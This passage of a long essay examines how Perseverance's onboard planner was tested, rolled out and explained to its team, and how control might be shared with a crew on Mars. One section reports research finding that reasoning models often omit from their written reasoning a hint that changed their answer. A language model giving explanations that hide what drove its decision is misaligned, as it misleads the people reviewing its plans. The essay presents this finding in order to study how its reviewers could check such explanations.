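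Reich and Chien report the following results for the whole campaign:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Verification activities, each a group of related tests | 35 |
| Test cases | 182 |
| Requirements or guidance items passed | 139 |
| Problems found in testing | 59 |
| Anomalies found in flight | 6 |

Parjan and Gaines give 154 requirements for the first release alone, so the two sources probably count requirements differently. The 59 problems are more informative than the 139 passes. They amount to about one for every three test cases, which suggests that the tests were demanding enough to expose faults, though it doesn't show how many faults were left. For some problems, the team wrote a flight rule telling operators what to avoid instead of fixing the software, and that protection works only if operators follow the rule.

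Testing capabilities one at a time can miss faults that appear only when several interact. To look for such faults, the team simulated plans that Perseverance had already carried out under the old method, mostly from sols 100 to 600, with the planner in control. The team had also intended to run many simulations with randomly varied conditions, but dropped this formal campaign because it had real plans and data to use instead.

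That decision is reasonable but not obviously right. Real plans show what operators ask of the rover, but random variations can include conditions that haven't occurred yet. A Martian year lasts about 669 sols, so plans from 500 sols don't cover every season, and heating, which depends on the season, was the planner's most troublesome task. The testers partly made up for this by feeding false temperatures into the simulations.

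The team could test the planner on real plans only because it was late. One original aim was to start using it 90 days after landing, but its use began more than two and a half years after landing. Reich and Chien say the random simulations "would have been critical at landing". The rover worked less efficiently during the delay, but the testers got better evidence, and the operators already knew the rover well when they started using the planner.

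Ground tests can miss faults, as an earlier experiment showed. In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent plan and carry out the work of its Deep Space 1 probe. Reich and Chien list the test as lasting 48 hours. Partway through, the program failed to switch off the probe's engine when it should have, because two of its processes were each waiting for a signal from the other, a fault called a deadlock. This deadlock happened only if the processes' steps fell in a particular order, which had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground. The team stopped the experiment and completed its remaining goals in a shorter run a few days later. A proof that Perseverance's scheduler always finishes would not rule out a deadlock between the scheduler and the program that carries out its schedule, so the rover's engineers needed other checks. According to Parjan and Gaines, the developers used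 model checking and automatic code analysis as well as tests.

### Handing over control in steps

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025), written by one of the engineers who carried out the rollout, describes how the team gradually gave the planner more control.

| Date | What the planner controlled |
|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | The rover's near-identical twin on Earth, including an autonomous drive |
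| May to July 2023, first session on Mars | About 30 minutes of dummy activities, which moved no machinery |
| Second session | More dummy activities, with radio contacts, heating, sleep and waking |
| Third session | A full sol of real science and engineering work |
| 2 to 14 August 2023 | The twin again, in a rehearsal of daily operations |
| From 5 October 2023 | Perseverance's daily work, with activities in a fixed order |
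| In a later release | Daily work, with freedom to reorder activities and add optional ones |

In the first half hour on Mars, the team tested whether the planner could start activities and abort those that ran too long. The team also deactivated the plan. It tried these ways of stopping the planner before letting it put the rover to sleep or move anything.

The August rehearsal used the staff, procedures and deadlines of a normal working day. The team did the planning on its days off to fit the rehearsal in while the real mission continued, which JPL had rarely if ever attempted. The rehearsal met all its stated objectives except one, heating that had to continue from one plan into the next, which worked only partially.

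The mission also had to prepare its staff. In July 2023, more than 150 of them took part in seven training sessions with over ten hours of material. The mission also created a temporary expert role, the Onboard Planner (OBP) Chair, to help check plans before transmission and work out afterwards what the planner had done. After about six months, other engineers took over these duties.

The role helped the mission meet the tracing condition of meaningful human control, because someone who understood the new software was always at work. Spreading that knowledge among several roles protects it if one person leaves, but could also leave each engineer understanding only part of the software.

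At first, the planner could shorten, lengthen or shift activities, but it had to keep them in the order people had chosen. This made the results easier to compare with the plan. Once operators were used to writing constraints and could see that the rover was saving energy, the team's main aim was to lift these restrictions. The second release let the planner start drives much earlier and add optional activities when there was enough time and power.

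The team never enabled the software's features for lengthening activities to fill spare time, aiming for preferred times and managing the volume of data to be sent to Earth. Waldram explains that their benefit didn't justify the testing and preparation they needed. The team also had to restrict the planner because of the hardware. Switching one heater on or off puts an extra load on the arm that handles samples, so the team forces the rover to stay awake through several activities when the planner would normally let it sleep.

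The team practised switching back and forth between the old and new methods but did not want to use both regularly. Operators would have needed training in two systems, and switching could have led to wrong commands. But a fallback that people seldom practise becomes less reliable, so either choice meant giving up some safety.

It did return to the old method from 8 November to 1 December 2023, when the Sun blocked communication with Mars, and again for an update of the flight software. A fault in the planner didn't cause either return, but the first suggests that the team preferred a fixed timetable for the weeks when it couldn't step in at all.

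### What the record shows about the planner

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had carried out over 400 plans covering more than 700 sols. In that time the rover drove over 20 kilometres and collected more than ten rock cores. The Sapphire Canyon sample, which may preserve signs of ancient microbial life, came from a three-sol plan under the planner's control. But people chose the rock, and the old method could also have scheduled the drilling.

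The few failures in flight came mostly from the information people gave the planner. Waldram attributes three and a half of six activity failures to problems with heating data, one and a half to the planner's own software, and one to a ground procedure, counting shared causes as halves. Engineers prepare the heating data with new scripts and then check it by hand, which is error-prone. The automatic scheduler has therefore made accurate inputs more important, as happened with keep-out zones and AutoNav.

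The team logged 25 anomalies in the new system, including the tools on Earth, up to early 2025, out of 159 for the mission over the same period. It caught far more of the 25 on the ground than on the rover, and none made the team return to the old method.

The planner has also had side effects that are not failures. It limits the battery's charge to 99.999 per cent, and the battery charges while the rover sleeps, so the planner sometimes keeps the rover awake to stay within the limit. This draws the battery lower than the older method of burning off the surplus in resistors, and so wastes some of the energy that the planner was designed to save.

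Even so, the savings appear to be real. During its first weeks, Perseverance drove 70 metres further than predicted on the way to its parking place for the communication blackout, which freed a sol for other work. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 per cent to the activities that people had directly requested. He considers it more valuable that the rover now needs fewer sols just to recharge, so a long series of observations finishes sooner.

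In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* reported a paper's finding that the planner had raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 per cent. That is plausible given the 7.7 per cent figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 7.7 per cent leaves out the sols saved on recharging.

Any such percentage depends on what the researchers compare the planner with. Between the early mission and 2025, the terrain changed, the drivers raised AutoNav's tilt limit and the team got better tools, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the effects of those changes to the planner. Part of the gain may also come from dropping pessimistic predictions. If 96 per cent of optional activities fit, operators with better forecasts could have put many of them into a fixed timetable. The planner's defenders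 can answer that operators are willing to include these activities only because the software will leave them out when the forecast is wrong.

The people making these assessments are mostly assessing their own work. Chien and Gaines helped to develop the planner, Parjan and Reich tested it, and Waldram led its later use. In *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) write that the rover's idle time has fallen "significantly", and all three worked on the project. They know the system better than anyone else and have published both its faults and its successes, but they chose what to measure. Planning time is a less flattering measure, since the team had aimed to write each plan in five hours and was averaging six and a half in early 2025.

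Waldram's evidence that operators trust the planner is weaker than the evidence that it saves energy. He summarizes their conclusion as "this thing works and it's better than what we had before", but doesn't report a survey of them. Chien (2025) argues that the trust is validated because there were few anomalies and, apart from the blackout, no one went back to the old method. But going back would have been disruptive, so a team with moderate doubts might also have kept using the planner. While preparing the change, the project had also told its scientists that the new system would not degrade their work, so some of them may have trusted the planner before its performance justified it.

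The flight record alone can't show that the system is safe enough either. If every sol carried the same independent risk, 700 sols without losing the rover would still be compatible with a risk of up to about 0.43 per cent a sol, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that upper limit, the chance of losing the rover in the next 100 sols would be 35 per cent. The case for a much lower risk rests on the tests, the limits that people set and the fault protection that still operates alongside the planner.

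An outside group could check the claimed gains without putting the rover at risk. The testers have simulated the planner on real plans from sols 385 to 410, when Perseverance was driving intensively towards the delta, to see how far the rover would have driven with it. The outside group could do the reverse with recent sols, using the recorded temperatures and activity lengths to estimate what a fixed timetable would have achieved. For a fair comparison, it would have to base the timetable on today's best forecasts, not the cautious ones operators used in 2022.

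## What must the machine explain to the mission team, and how?

Perseverance's Onboard Planner may move activities, start them early or leave them out, so the people who write a plan need to predict what the rover will do with it. Engineers who read the rover's data afterwards need to work out what it did, especially if something failed. Managers and officials may have to justify the rover's choice to NASA's leadership or to another country whose lander the rover has damaged.

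| Purpose | Typical question | Who asks | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Will the rover still take the pictures if the drive runs late? | Planners, before transmission | A simulation, and knowledge of how the software usually behaves |
| Diagnosis | Why did the rover skip the pictures? | Engineers, after the data arrive | A record of the conditions and steps that led to the schedule |
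| Justification | Was it reasonable to let software decide this, within these limits? | Managers, officials and outside investigators | The human decisions behind the limits, with reasons |

An explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another. A list of every number the planner computed might help an engineer find a fault, but it wouldn't show an official that the battery limit was sensible.

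*Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) lists five aims for the planner's tools on Earth. They include predictability before a plan runs and analysis of what happened afterwards, but none concerns justification to outsiders. The mission's planning program, COCPIT, provides part of that justification through a section where the team records an activity's scientific purpose (Deliz, Connell and colleagues, *COCPIT*). This record can show why scientists wanted a measurement, but not why the team trusted software to decide when, or whether, to take it.

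### Predicting the schedule

The Mars 2020 team originally intended to simulate many of the ways a plan could unfold and prevent the bad ones. According to Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, the team now simulates only the most likely version of the sol and reacts to problems when they occur. They argue that ordinary restrictions remove most of the variation between versions. For example, most of the cameras work in daylight, and several instruments share a mast or an arm. Simulating one version saves planning time, but the people who approve the plan don't see the unusual versions, which they would most need a warning about.

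Hazelrig and colleagues also advise teaching people the planner's biases. About nine times out of ten, the planner starts an activity as early as people have allowed, even if that wastes energy, whereas an experienced operator might expect it to choose a time that minimizes heating. Someone who knows about this bias can often predict the schedule without any tool, and can set a later permitted start to save energy.

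Predictions still go wrong because the tools on Earth and the software on Mars use different data. The team's simulation contains real flight software, but Connell and colleagues note that it relies on predicted temperatures and battery charge. It may also reschedule activities at different times than the rover does, because real activities run longer or shorter than expected.

The developers also built workarounds for hardware and software limits into the heating calculations, where operators can't see them. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the rover therefore sometimes seems not to "obey the laws of physics". In early 2025 the mission had three different power models that nobody had reconciled, so a clear explanation based on one of them could still be wrong about the rover.

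### How Crosscheck finds the obstacle

If a scheduler puts an activity at a bad time, people can usually see which constraint they forgot to write down. A missing activity is harder to explain, because the schedule doesn't show what kept it out. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool JPL built for this problem. It works with Copilot, a scheduler on Earth that uses the same core algorithm as the planner on Mars, so the team can look for clashes before sending the plan.

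Crosscheck first finds the earliest point in the scheduler's priority order at which the missing activity no longer fits. It uses a binary search, which halves the range of possible answers at each step:

1. Try to schedule the missing activity after only about half of the activities that normally come before it.
2. If it fits, the obstacle comes later in the order, so add more activities. If it doesn't fit, the obstacle is already present, so try fewer.
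3. Repeat until only one position is left.

Suppose 15 activities come before the missing one, which stops fitting once the sixth is in place. Crosscheck tries the missing activity after the first seven, and it doesn't fit. It fits after the first three and after the first five, but not after the first six. Crosscheck has therefore identified the sixth activity in four runs of the scheduler. With 100 activities, it would need about seven runs, while trying each position in turn could take 100.

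This works because the scheduler never moves an activity once it has placed it, so each added activity normally leaves less room for the missing one. This simplification causes the planner to miss some good schedules, but it also makes the planner's failures easier to explain.

There are exceptions, because one activity can make another possible. A measurement may require the rover's drill to be stowed, and several earlier activities might stow it. If Crosscheck tested the measurement with only some of those activities, it could identify the wrong step as the problem, so it ignores such a requirement until the trial includes every higher-priority activity that could meet it.

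### Three constraints that can't all hold

Crosscheck next identifies the constraints responsible at that step. For each type of constraint, the scheduler calculates "valid intervals", the stretches of time in which that constraint would allow the whole activity. The seven types include permitted hours, links to other activities, shared equipment and conflicts with radio passes. The activity fits only if the valid intervals for all its constraints overlap for long enough.

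Suppose the rover has to spend an hour taking close-up pictures with its arm, in a plan that runs from 09:00 to 16:00. The times are invented:

| Constraint | Valid intervals |
|---|---|
| Permitted hours | 10:00–14:00 |
| Arm free | 09:00–11:30 and 13:30–16:00 |
| After the drive, which ends at 12:00 | 12:00–16:00 |

Crosscheck tests each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops at the first size that produces a failure. Each constraint alone leaves more than an hour. The combinations give these results:

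| Combination | Longest common interval | Room for an hour? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted hours and arm free | 10:00–11:30 | Yes |
| Permitted hours and after the drive | 12:00–14:00 | Yes |
| Arm free and after the drive | 13:30–16:00 | Yes |
| All three | 13:30–14:00 | No |

Together, the three constraints leave no time for the pictures. Planners could make time by allowing the pictures to continue until 14:30, finishing the arm's other work by 13:00, or ending the drive by 10:30. Changing any other constraint would not help.

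Someone who compared these constraints two at a time would find no conflict. Three constraints can conflict only as a group if at least one has a gap, like the arm's between 11:30 and 13:30. If each constraint allowed one unbroken interval, the time common to all three would run from the latest start to the earliest finish. Those two limits come from at most two constraints, so if all three conflicted, two of them would conflict on their own.

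Seven types of constraint can be combined in 127 ways, but the search tests at most 63 of them if it stops at groups of three. Agrawal and colleagues report that realistic plans had never produced a conflict involving more than three types. Because the search stops at the smallest group size that produces a conflict, it can report a conflicting pair and miss a separate conflict among three other types. Planners would find the second conflict only after fixing the first and rerunning the scheduler.

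Sometimes the constraints leave enough time for an activity, but the rover lacks the energy or can't heat a motor at the right hour. The scheduler then reports which limit it would have broken at each start time it tried. Planners can click on a graph to see which activities had used the most energy by then. In one example from the paper, heating the driving motors had used about 232 watt-hours and heating the arm about 162.

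This list can mislead planners if the battery became full after some of the listed activities. The energy those activities used no longer matters, but the 2020 version of Crosscheck still listed them, so a planner might move one and gain nothing.

### What users thought of it

Before the landing, the developers held weekly sessions in which science planners made plans and used Crosscheck to diagnose failures. Agrawal and colleagues report positive feedback. In most cases, users could tell what to change by reading the note attached to the missing activity. However, some terms, such as "valid intervals", were unfamiliar to people without a background in scheduling, and users needed to know how Copilot works to understand everything on the screen.

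The paper doesn't report how many people took part, how often they chose the right repair, or how well they did without the tool. The feedback is encouraging, but Crosscheck's own developers collected it, and it doesn't measure the tool's effect.

Crosscheck explains the schedule that Copilot makes on Earth. The ground system included this explainable scheduling tool by March 2021, according to Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021), and Connell and colleagues still listed it among the team's tools in February 2025. The team follows events on Mars with SP Dashboard, which displays the schedule as it changes through the sol. Another program, AutoRML, copies the original plan and changes its times to match the latest data from the rover.

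### Reconstructing a decision on Earth

The planner runs about 16 times a sol, and a single run can go through many versions of the schedule. Sending every step to Earth would take radio time away from scientific data. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes how the rover instead sends a compact file called PlanSummary. It contains the schedule, the state of each activity, and the conditions at the start and end of the run. On Earth, a program called test_gen reruns the planner's own code from those starting conditions. Engineers can then see every step, as well as the planner's estimates of energy, power and equipment use.

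Suppose, for illustration, that the planner considers 30 activities in each run, tries 50 start times for each activity, and uses 100 bytes to describe each attempt. A full record of 16 runs would take 2.4 megabytes. Summaries of the same runs, at 100 bytes per activity, would take 48 kilobytes, one-fiftieth as much.

The method works if the same code always produces the same result from the same starting conditions. A replay could mislead the team in several ways:

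- The team might use a different version of the software, or different settings, from those on the rover.
- The summary might round a number. If the battery had to stay above 40 per cent and would have fallen to 39.96, rounding could make the replay accept an activity that the planner on Mars had rejected.
- A memory error on the rover, or an unusual order of events like the one that caused the deadlock on Deep Space 1, might not occur again in the replay.

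Engineers can catch many of these problems by comparing the replayed schedule with the one in the summary. If the two differ, the replay has not explained the rover's behaviour. A match is good evidence but not proof, since different steps can lead to the same schedule.

Even an exact replay repeats any false information the software received. If engineers reran Schiaparelli's landing software with the same false orientation estimate, it would shut off the thrusters again, and each step would follow from the last. To find the cause, they would have to compare the recorded conditions with independent evidence, such as the radar's readings.

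### Why this and not that?

People who ask why a machine did something often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation explains why the system did one thing rather than another. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) illustrates this with two simulated rovers that have to sample rock and soil and photograph a target. In the first plan, which takes 53.003 units of time, Rover0 samples the rock and Rover1 does the rest.

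Suppose a person asks why Rover0 sampled the rock. The plan is short enough for anyone to see that Rover0 did it so that it could send the data later, so the person probably wants to know why Rover1 didn't do it. Fox and colleagues remove Rover0's sampling action from the available options and run the planner again. Rover1 now does everything, and the plan takes 63.006 units because Rover1 has to send the rock data after its other transmissions. So the answer is that using Rover1 would take about ten units longer.

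The person might then ask why Rover0 does nothing in the second plan. When Fox and colleagues require the planner to use Rover0 somewhere, it sends Rover0 on a pointless drive. When they require Rover0 to achieve one of the goals without sampling the rock, the planner finds no plan. Rover0 can't reach the soil, and only Rover1 carries a camera suited to the target. Replanning shows that the alternatives are worse or impossible, but Fox and colleagues have to find these reasons themselves.

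Another complication is that if someone proposes a different step, the planner may immediately undo it and return to its original plan. Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding this, though the planner may still rejoin the original plan a few steps later. The explanation can then compare the costs of the two routes to the point where they meet.

People also have to choose what to compare. The example compares time, but someone worried about contamination would want to compare the plans' risks to Mars. In the earlier case of the doubtful hollow, the choice between crossing it and going around it depended on how many sols of lost work people considered as bad as contamination. Software could report the better route for any figure, but the people who chose the figure would have to justify it themselves.

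If a contrastive test produces a worse schedule, that also shows only that this planner found nothing better. Perseverance's planner can miss good schedules, so the test might produce a better one than the rover's. The team would then have found a weakness in the planner rather than a justification for its choice.

### Software designed to explain itself

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes making robots explainable from the start. In this design, a central part of the software receives all the robot's information. One program there makes the high-level decisions, and another, called the Explainer, stores the information needed to explain them. The decision program uses explicit statements, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", to choose among plans that people have written in advance. The design restricts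 neural networks to narrower jobs, such as classifying camera images.

One example is a rover that measures radiation at set points in a nuclear waste store. If the rover goes to point C instead of point B, the Explainer can trace the change to an apparent obstacle and the rule against collisions. It can also show the operator a picture, which is important because the rover may have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle.

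An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to point X, which is too close to a waste drum. The Explainer would have the decision program evaluate the instruction without moving the rover, then report the rule that prevents the move. Luckcuck and colleagues call this a dry run.

Dry runs could help with planetary protection. Before a drive, an officer could ask why the rover can't enter the doubtful hollow. If nobody had marked the hollow, the dry run would show that the rover was free to enter, and the team could still draw a keep-out zone. A copy of the software on Earth could do the dry run without using the rover's slow processor. But this would help only if the officer already suspected the hollow.

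Luckcuck and colleagues had not implemented the design when they wrote the paper. They also acknowledge that research on good explanations is at an early stage. Two of the user studies they cite had only 30 and 38 participants, and in the larger one, people may have preferred some explanations for being longer and more detailed.

### When a neural network makes the plan

Engineers can rerun Perseverance's planner and follow each step, and they could read the explicit statements in Luckcuck's design. A large neural network is much harder to follow because its output depends on millions or billions of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. A language model can generate a fluent English explanation of its plan, but it produces the explanation in much the same way as the plan, and the explanation may leave out what led to the plan.

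In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions to test whether models' written reasoning would mention them. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a plausible explanation of a decision can leave out something that determined it.

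Checking a plan is a different safeguard from trusting its explanation. When Claude proposed routes for Perseverance in December 2025, engineers simulated them and drivers reviewed them. These checks tested the routes themselves, so they would have worked even if Claude's stated reasons were false. False reasons could still mislead drivers about later routes. If a model's stated reason for avoiding a patch of ground is sand, drivers may assume that it will avoid sand next time.

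Engineers could test such a claim by adapting Fox and colleagues' method. They could remove the sand from the map and ask for another route. If the model still avoided the same ground, sand was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. They would have to repeat the test several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

This variation also makes replays harder. To reconstruct a route, the team would have to keep the exact version of the model, its full input and its settings. If an outside company ran the model and later withdrew it, the team might not be able to repeat the decision.

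### Requirements that people can test

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, such as users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. At one of the levels for users, a system must briefly explain its latest action on request. At the next, it must explain what it would do in a given situation. These two levels roughly match the mission team's needs for diagnosis and prediction.

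A mission could use the standard to decide how much transparency each group needs and check whether the system provides it. But a system can offer an explanation that is false or that nobody understands, so the mission would need further tests. For a planner on Mars, these might include:

| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Planners can predict the schedule | They write down which activities will run if a drive ends 30 minutes late, then compare their answers with a simulation |
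| Engineers can diagnose a failure | An engineer who didn't write the software looks for a planted fault in one sol's data, within a normal shift |
| Replays match what happened | The replayed schedule agrees with the rover's summary for every run in a sample of sols |
| The software respects a forbidden zone | A dry run of an order to enter the zone fails, and the software reports the zone as the reason |
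| Officials can justify a limit | An outsider can trace the limit to a named person, a date and a written reason |
| A model's stated reason affects its plan | Engineers change the fact that the model cites and see whether the plan changes |

The test for officials needs no new software, only good records.

However, explanations may increase people's trust without improving their judgement. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. On a Mars mission, a convincing explanation might lead a reviewer to examine the plan less carefully.

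Explanations could make review less effective if they lead the reviewer to accept more proposals unexamined. The earlier waiting rule used invented error rates of 2 per cent for the machine and 0.5 per cent for a person. At those rates, a reviewer who accepts half of the proposals unexamined prevents 0.5 × (0.02 − 0.005) = 0.0075 errors per proposal, or 0.75 per 100. If explanations raised the unexamined share to 80 per cent, the reviewer would prevent only 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 errors per proposal, or 0.4 per 100, even if the explanations also made the reviewer perfect at judging the rest.

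Crosscheck is less vulnerable to this objection, because planners can test what it reports by changing one of the constraints it lists and rerunning the scheduler to see whether the activity fits. But it explains only why activities were left out, so planners get no warning from it about an activity that fits the schedule but should never have been in the plan.

A mission could measure how explanations affect reviewers' judgement by planting errors in a set of plans and giving the plans to two groups, only one of which also gets the machine's explanations. If that group is more confident but catches no more errors than the other, the team should keep the explanations for diagnosing faults and leave them out of the approval process.

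## Who decides when there is a crew on Mars?

Astronauts on Mars would depend on machines for air, water and warmth, so a bad automatic decision could kill them. The people who review a rover's plan on Earth face no such danger. The crew could also supervise machines live, watching a rover or an air pump at work and stopping it at once, which no controller on Earth can do. But the crew, mission control and the software would all share control of the machines, and their decisions would sometimes conflict.

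No crew has been to Mars, so the evidence comes from NASA's rules for other crewed missions and from experiments on the International Space Station and in mock habitats on Earth.

### What NASA's rules give the crew

Human-rating is NASA's process for certifying that a spacecraft is safe enough to carry people. The current technical standard (NASA, 2023) takes its requirements unchanged from an older directive. NASA deferred many of its experts' comments, including those about its plans for the Moon and Mars, to a later revision. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) applies similar requirements to missions beyond low Earth orbit.

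In NASA's standard, an "autonomous" spacecraft works without help from Earth, and an "automated" one works without human control. A lander that an astronaut steers by hand without help from Earth is therefore autonomous, even though the lander itself makes no decisions.

| Subject | What the spacecraft must allow | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Crew control | The crew can monitor and control it where the mission needs this, or where it would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort | Engineers decide how detailed the control is, for example a throttle instead of separate fuel valves |
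| Manual override | The crew can overrule high-level automation, including an automatic abort | Only if the switch to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophic event |
| Steering | The crew can choose any path the spacecraft can fly, not just the software's options | Not when nothing can steer, as under a parachute |
| Loss of contact | The functions that keep the crew alive work without Earth | Each programme decides how many emergencies to cover, with all of them as the goal |
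| Remote control | People elsewhere can take control, under the same conditions as the crew | Contact need not be continuous |

A catastrophic event means the death or permanent disability of someone on board, or the loss of a major part of the spacecraft that could lead to either. The spacecraft must also be able to receive at least one accidental command without a catastrophic event, even after something else has failed. This requirement protects against slips, but not against an astronaut who deliberately does the wrong thing for what seems like a good reason.

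Bayt acknowledges that engineers can rarely prove complex software free of dangerous behaviour, so the crewed system must be able to limit the damage. Spare computers may not help, because the same program can fail on all of them under the same unexpected condition. Restarting them could take longer than the crew has. Where possible, Bayt prefers a backup that works differently, possibly with different software.

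These control requirements give the crew and mission control overlapping powers but don't rank them. A code of conduct in US federal regulations ranks them for the space station. The flight director on the ground directs operations, and the commander works under that direction but may act alone in urgent safety matters. Under the same arrangement on Mars, the commander would have to handle alone every emergency that developed faster than a message could travel to Earth and back.

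The rules also have gaps for Mars. Bayt's specific abort requirements cover the Moon and Earth orbit. A lunar crew must be able to stop work and go home, or shelter in a safe haven until it can next take off. Bayt also allows some slow-acting hazards to depend on help from Earth if the crew can leave in another spacecraft. That exemption makes little sense on Mars, where the journey home takes months and the crew may first have to wait more than a year for the planets to line up.

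NASA's rules apply to its own astronauts and those it sponsors. The rules for a private crew would depend on what its government required when authorising and supervising the mission.

### When an override is dangerous

Engineers have to work out before launch when the crew can safely take over from the software. Bayt leaves the details to the programme's manager and technical authorities. An astronaut's power to overrule the software therefore depends on decisions that people on Earth made years earlier.

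Landing is the clearest example. Close to the ground, leaving even poor software in control may be safer than handing over to an astronaut. If a lander is falling at 80 metres a second and the astronaut needs three seconds to take over, it drops 240 metres before anyone is properly in charge.

Suppose the Schiaparelli lander had carried a crew. Its software shut off the engines because it had computed that the lander was underground, and the lander hit the surface 34 seconds later. Manual control might have saved the crew if they had reacted quickly enough to leave time for braking. But a display that took its altitude from the same software would have shown them the same false figure. Bayt's guidance on manual steering calls for tools such as instruments, video and windows. A window would have been more useful here than that display because it wouldn't have depended on the faulty estimate.

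The crew can also be wrong to override the software. A lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing, so an astronaut who silences a low-oxygen alarm because they feel fine may already be impaired. The habitat's software could require a second astronaut, breathing air from a different module, to confirm the override. The requirements that NASA considers necessary for human-rating cover overriding and shutting down automation and robots, but also a safe mode for automation and an audit of inhibited alerts.

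### Control by degrees

A crew would seldom want full manual control and full autonomy to be the only options for running a machine. In the late 1990s, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, proposed systems that can change their level of autonomy while running. The user, another system or the machine itself may make the change.

A machine's level of autonomy depends on how complex its commands are, how many of its subsystems it controls, when it may override a person and how long it works unattended. A rover that accepts "find evidence of stratification in a rock" has more autonomy than one that accepts "go straight 10 metres". An astronaut might steer only the rover's camera while the software keeps driving, or drive the rover while the software stops them from overturning it or draining its batteries. Dorais and colleagues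 wanted people to be able to step in wherever they liked but to need to as rarely as possible.

Dorais and colleagues' main practical argument concerns the crew's time. One schedule for a crew of eight allowed each person an hour a day to monitor, maintain and repair equipment, or eight hours in total. They expected a first crew of four to six. If the work stayed the same, each of four people would have to spend two hours a day on it. On space shuttle flights, by comparison, dozens of people on the ground monitored the systems around the clock.

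In one imagined scenario at a Mars base, the power system finds a faulty circuit and routes electricity around it. The next day, two astronauts go out to repair the circuit while a third monitors from inside and rovers carry the tools. Another astronaut changes a wick in the water system by hand, and the software warns them if they forget to switch off the evaporator first. When the crew's goals or preferences change, they tell the planning software, which works out a new schedule.

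Later systems kept much of this. Bonasso and Kortenkamp later worked on PRIDE, an electronic procedure system that lets operators carry out some steps themselves and give others to software. Perseverance's drive modes and the off switches required by Europe's ECSS standard also let people choose a level of autonomy for each function. The rover's team has to choose before a drive because of the light delay, but a crew on Mars could choose during the drive, as Dorais and colleagues intended.

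Changing a system's level of autonomy can leave a function with nobody controlling it. An astronaut might take manual control of an air valve for a repair and forget to hand it back, while everyone else assumes that the software is regulating the air. The crew needs a display showing who controls each function, and mission control needs the same information, even though it arrives late. Without it, a command from Earth could move a valve that an astronaut has opened for cleaning.

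### Experiments with delay

In an experiment that Kintz and colleagues reported in 2016, three astronauts aboard the space station and 18 support staff did some tasks with normal communications and others with a delay of 50 seconds each way. With the delay, communication was worse, the crew's well-being suffered and people reported more stress and frustration. Interviews suggested that the delay mattered most for tasks that needed a lot of discussion or gave the crew little freedom to act alone. Three astronauts are a very small sample, and 50 seconds is about a quarter of the shortest one-way delay to Mars.

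Jeremy Frank and colleagues at NASA tested delays of up to 300 seconds in a mock habitat on Earth, in scenarios that included equipment failures and medical emergencies. Under procedures like the space station's, workload generally rose with the delay for both the crew and the flight controllers. Text messages and better procedure displays and warning tools reduced the workload. With those tools, the crew's workload no longer rose when the delay went from 50 to 300 seconds. This suggests that designers can reduce some of the burden, although 300 seconds is near the lower end of the range of delays for Mars.

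In 2009 six men spent 105 days in a sealed habitat in Moscow, with more control over their own work in the final weeks. Nick Kanas and colleagues reported that the crew's mood and sense of self-direction improved and that the crew met its goals, but mission control staff reported some anxiety and confusion about their role. The crew may also have felt better because they were about to get out. Participants in a mock habitat also know that someone will open the door in a real emergency.

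None of these experiments shows that a crew could solve a serious, unfamiliar fault without the specialists on Earth. NASA researchers who studied the space station's fault records found that problems needing urgent diagnosis by experts on the ground arose a few times a year. Dorais and colleagues use a mission plan with 150 days of travel to Mars, 619 days there and 110 days back. If we assume two such faults a year for illustration, a crew would face about five on that trip. If the faults were independent, the chance of none would be below 1 per cent.

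A Mars spacecraft might have fewer faults than the station because it would be smaller, but it would get no deliveries of spare parts.

### A leak with someone inside

Bayt requires a crewed spacecraft to be able to isolate faults that could cause a catastrophic event. Suppose a habitat has two modules joined by an open hatch, which the software can close. A hole opens in one module while an astronaut is working there.

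How long the crew has depends on the size of the hole. Mars's thin atmosphere is close to a vacuum, so air at room temperature would escape at a nearly constant speed. The time in seconds for the pressure to fall by half is roughly

t = 0.69 × V ÷ (200 × A),

where V is the volume of air in cubic metres and A is the area of the hole in square metres. Half of normal pressure is about what people breathe at 5,500 metres on Earth, where newcomers soon have trouble thinking clearly. If each module holds 100 cubic metres of ordinary air, the formula gives these times:

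| Width of the hole | Time to half pressure, hatch closed | Time to half pressure, hatch open | Pressure lost in the first minute, hatch open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 18 minutes | 37 minutes | 2% |
| 5 cm | 2.9 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 11% |
| 20 cm | 11 seconds | 22 seconds | 85% |

Closing the hatch protects the rest of the crew but halves the time left for the person in the leaking module. An answer from Earth takes at least six minutes, so mission control can help only with the smallest hole, and only when Mars is close enough to Earth.

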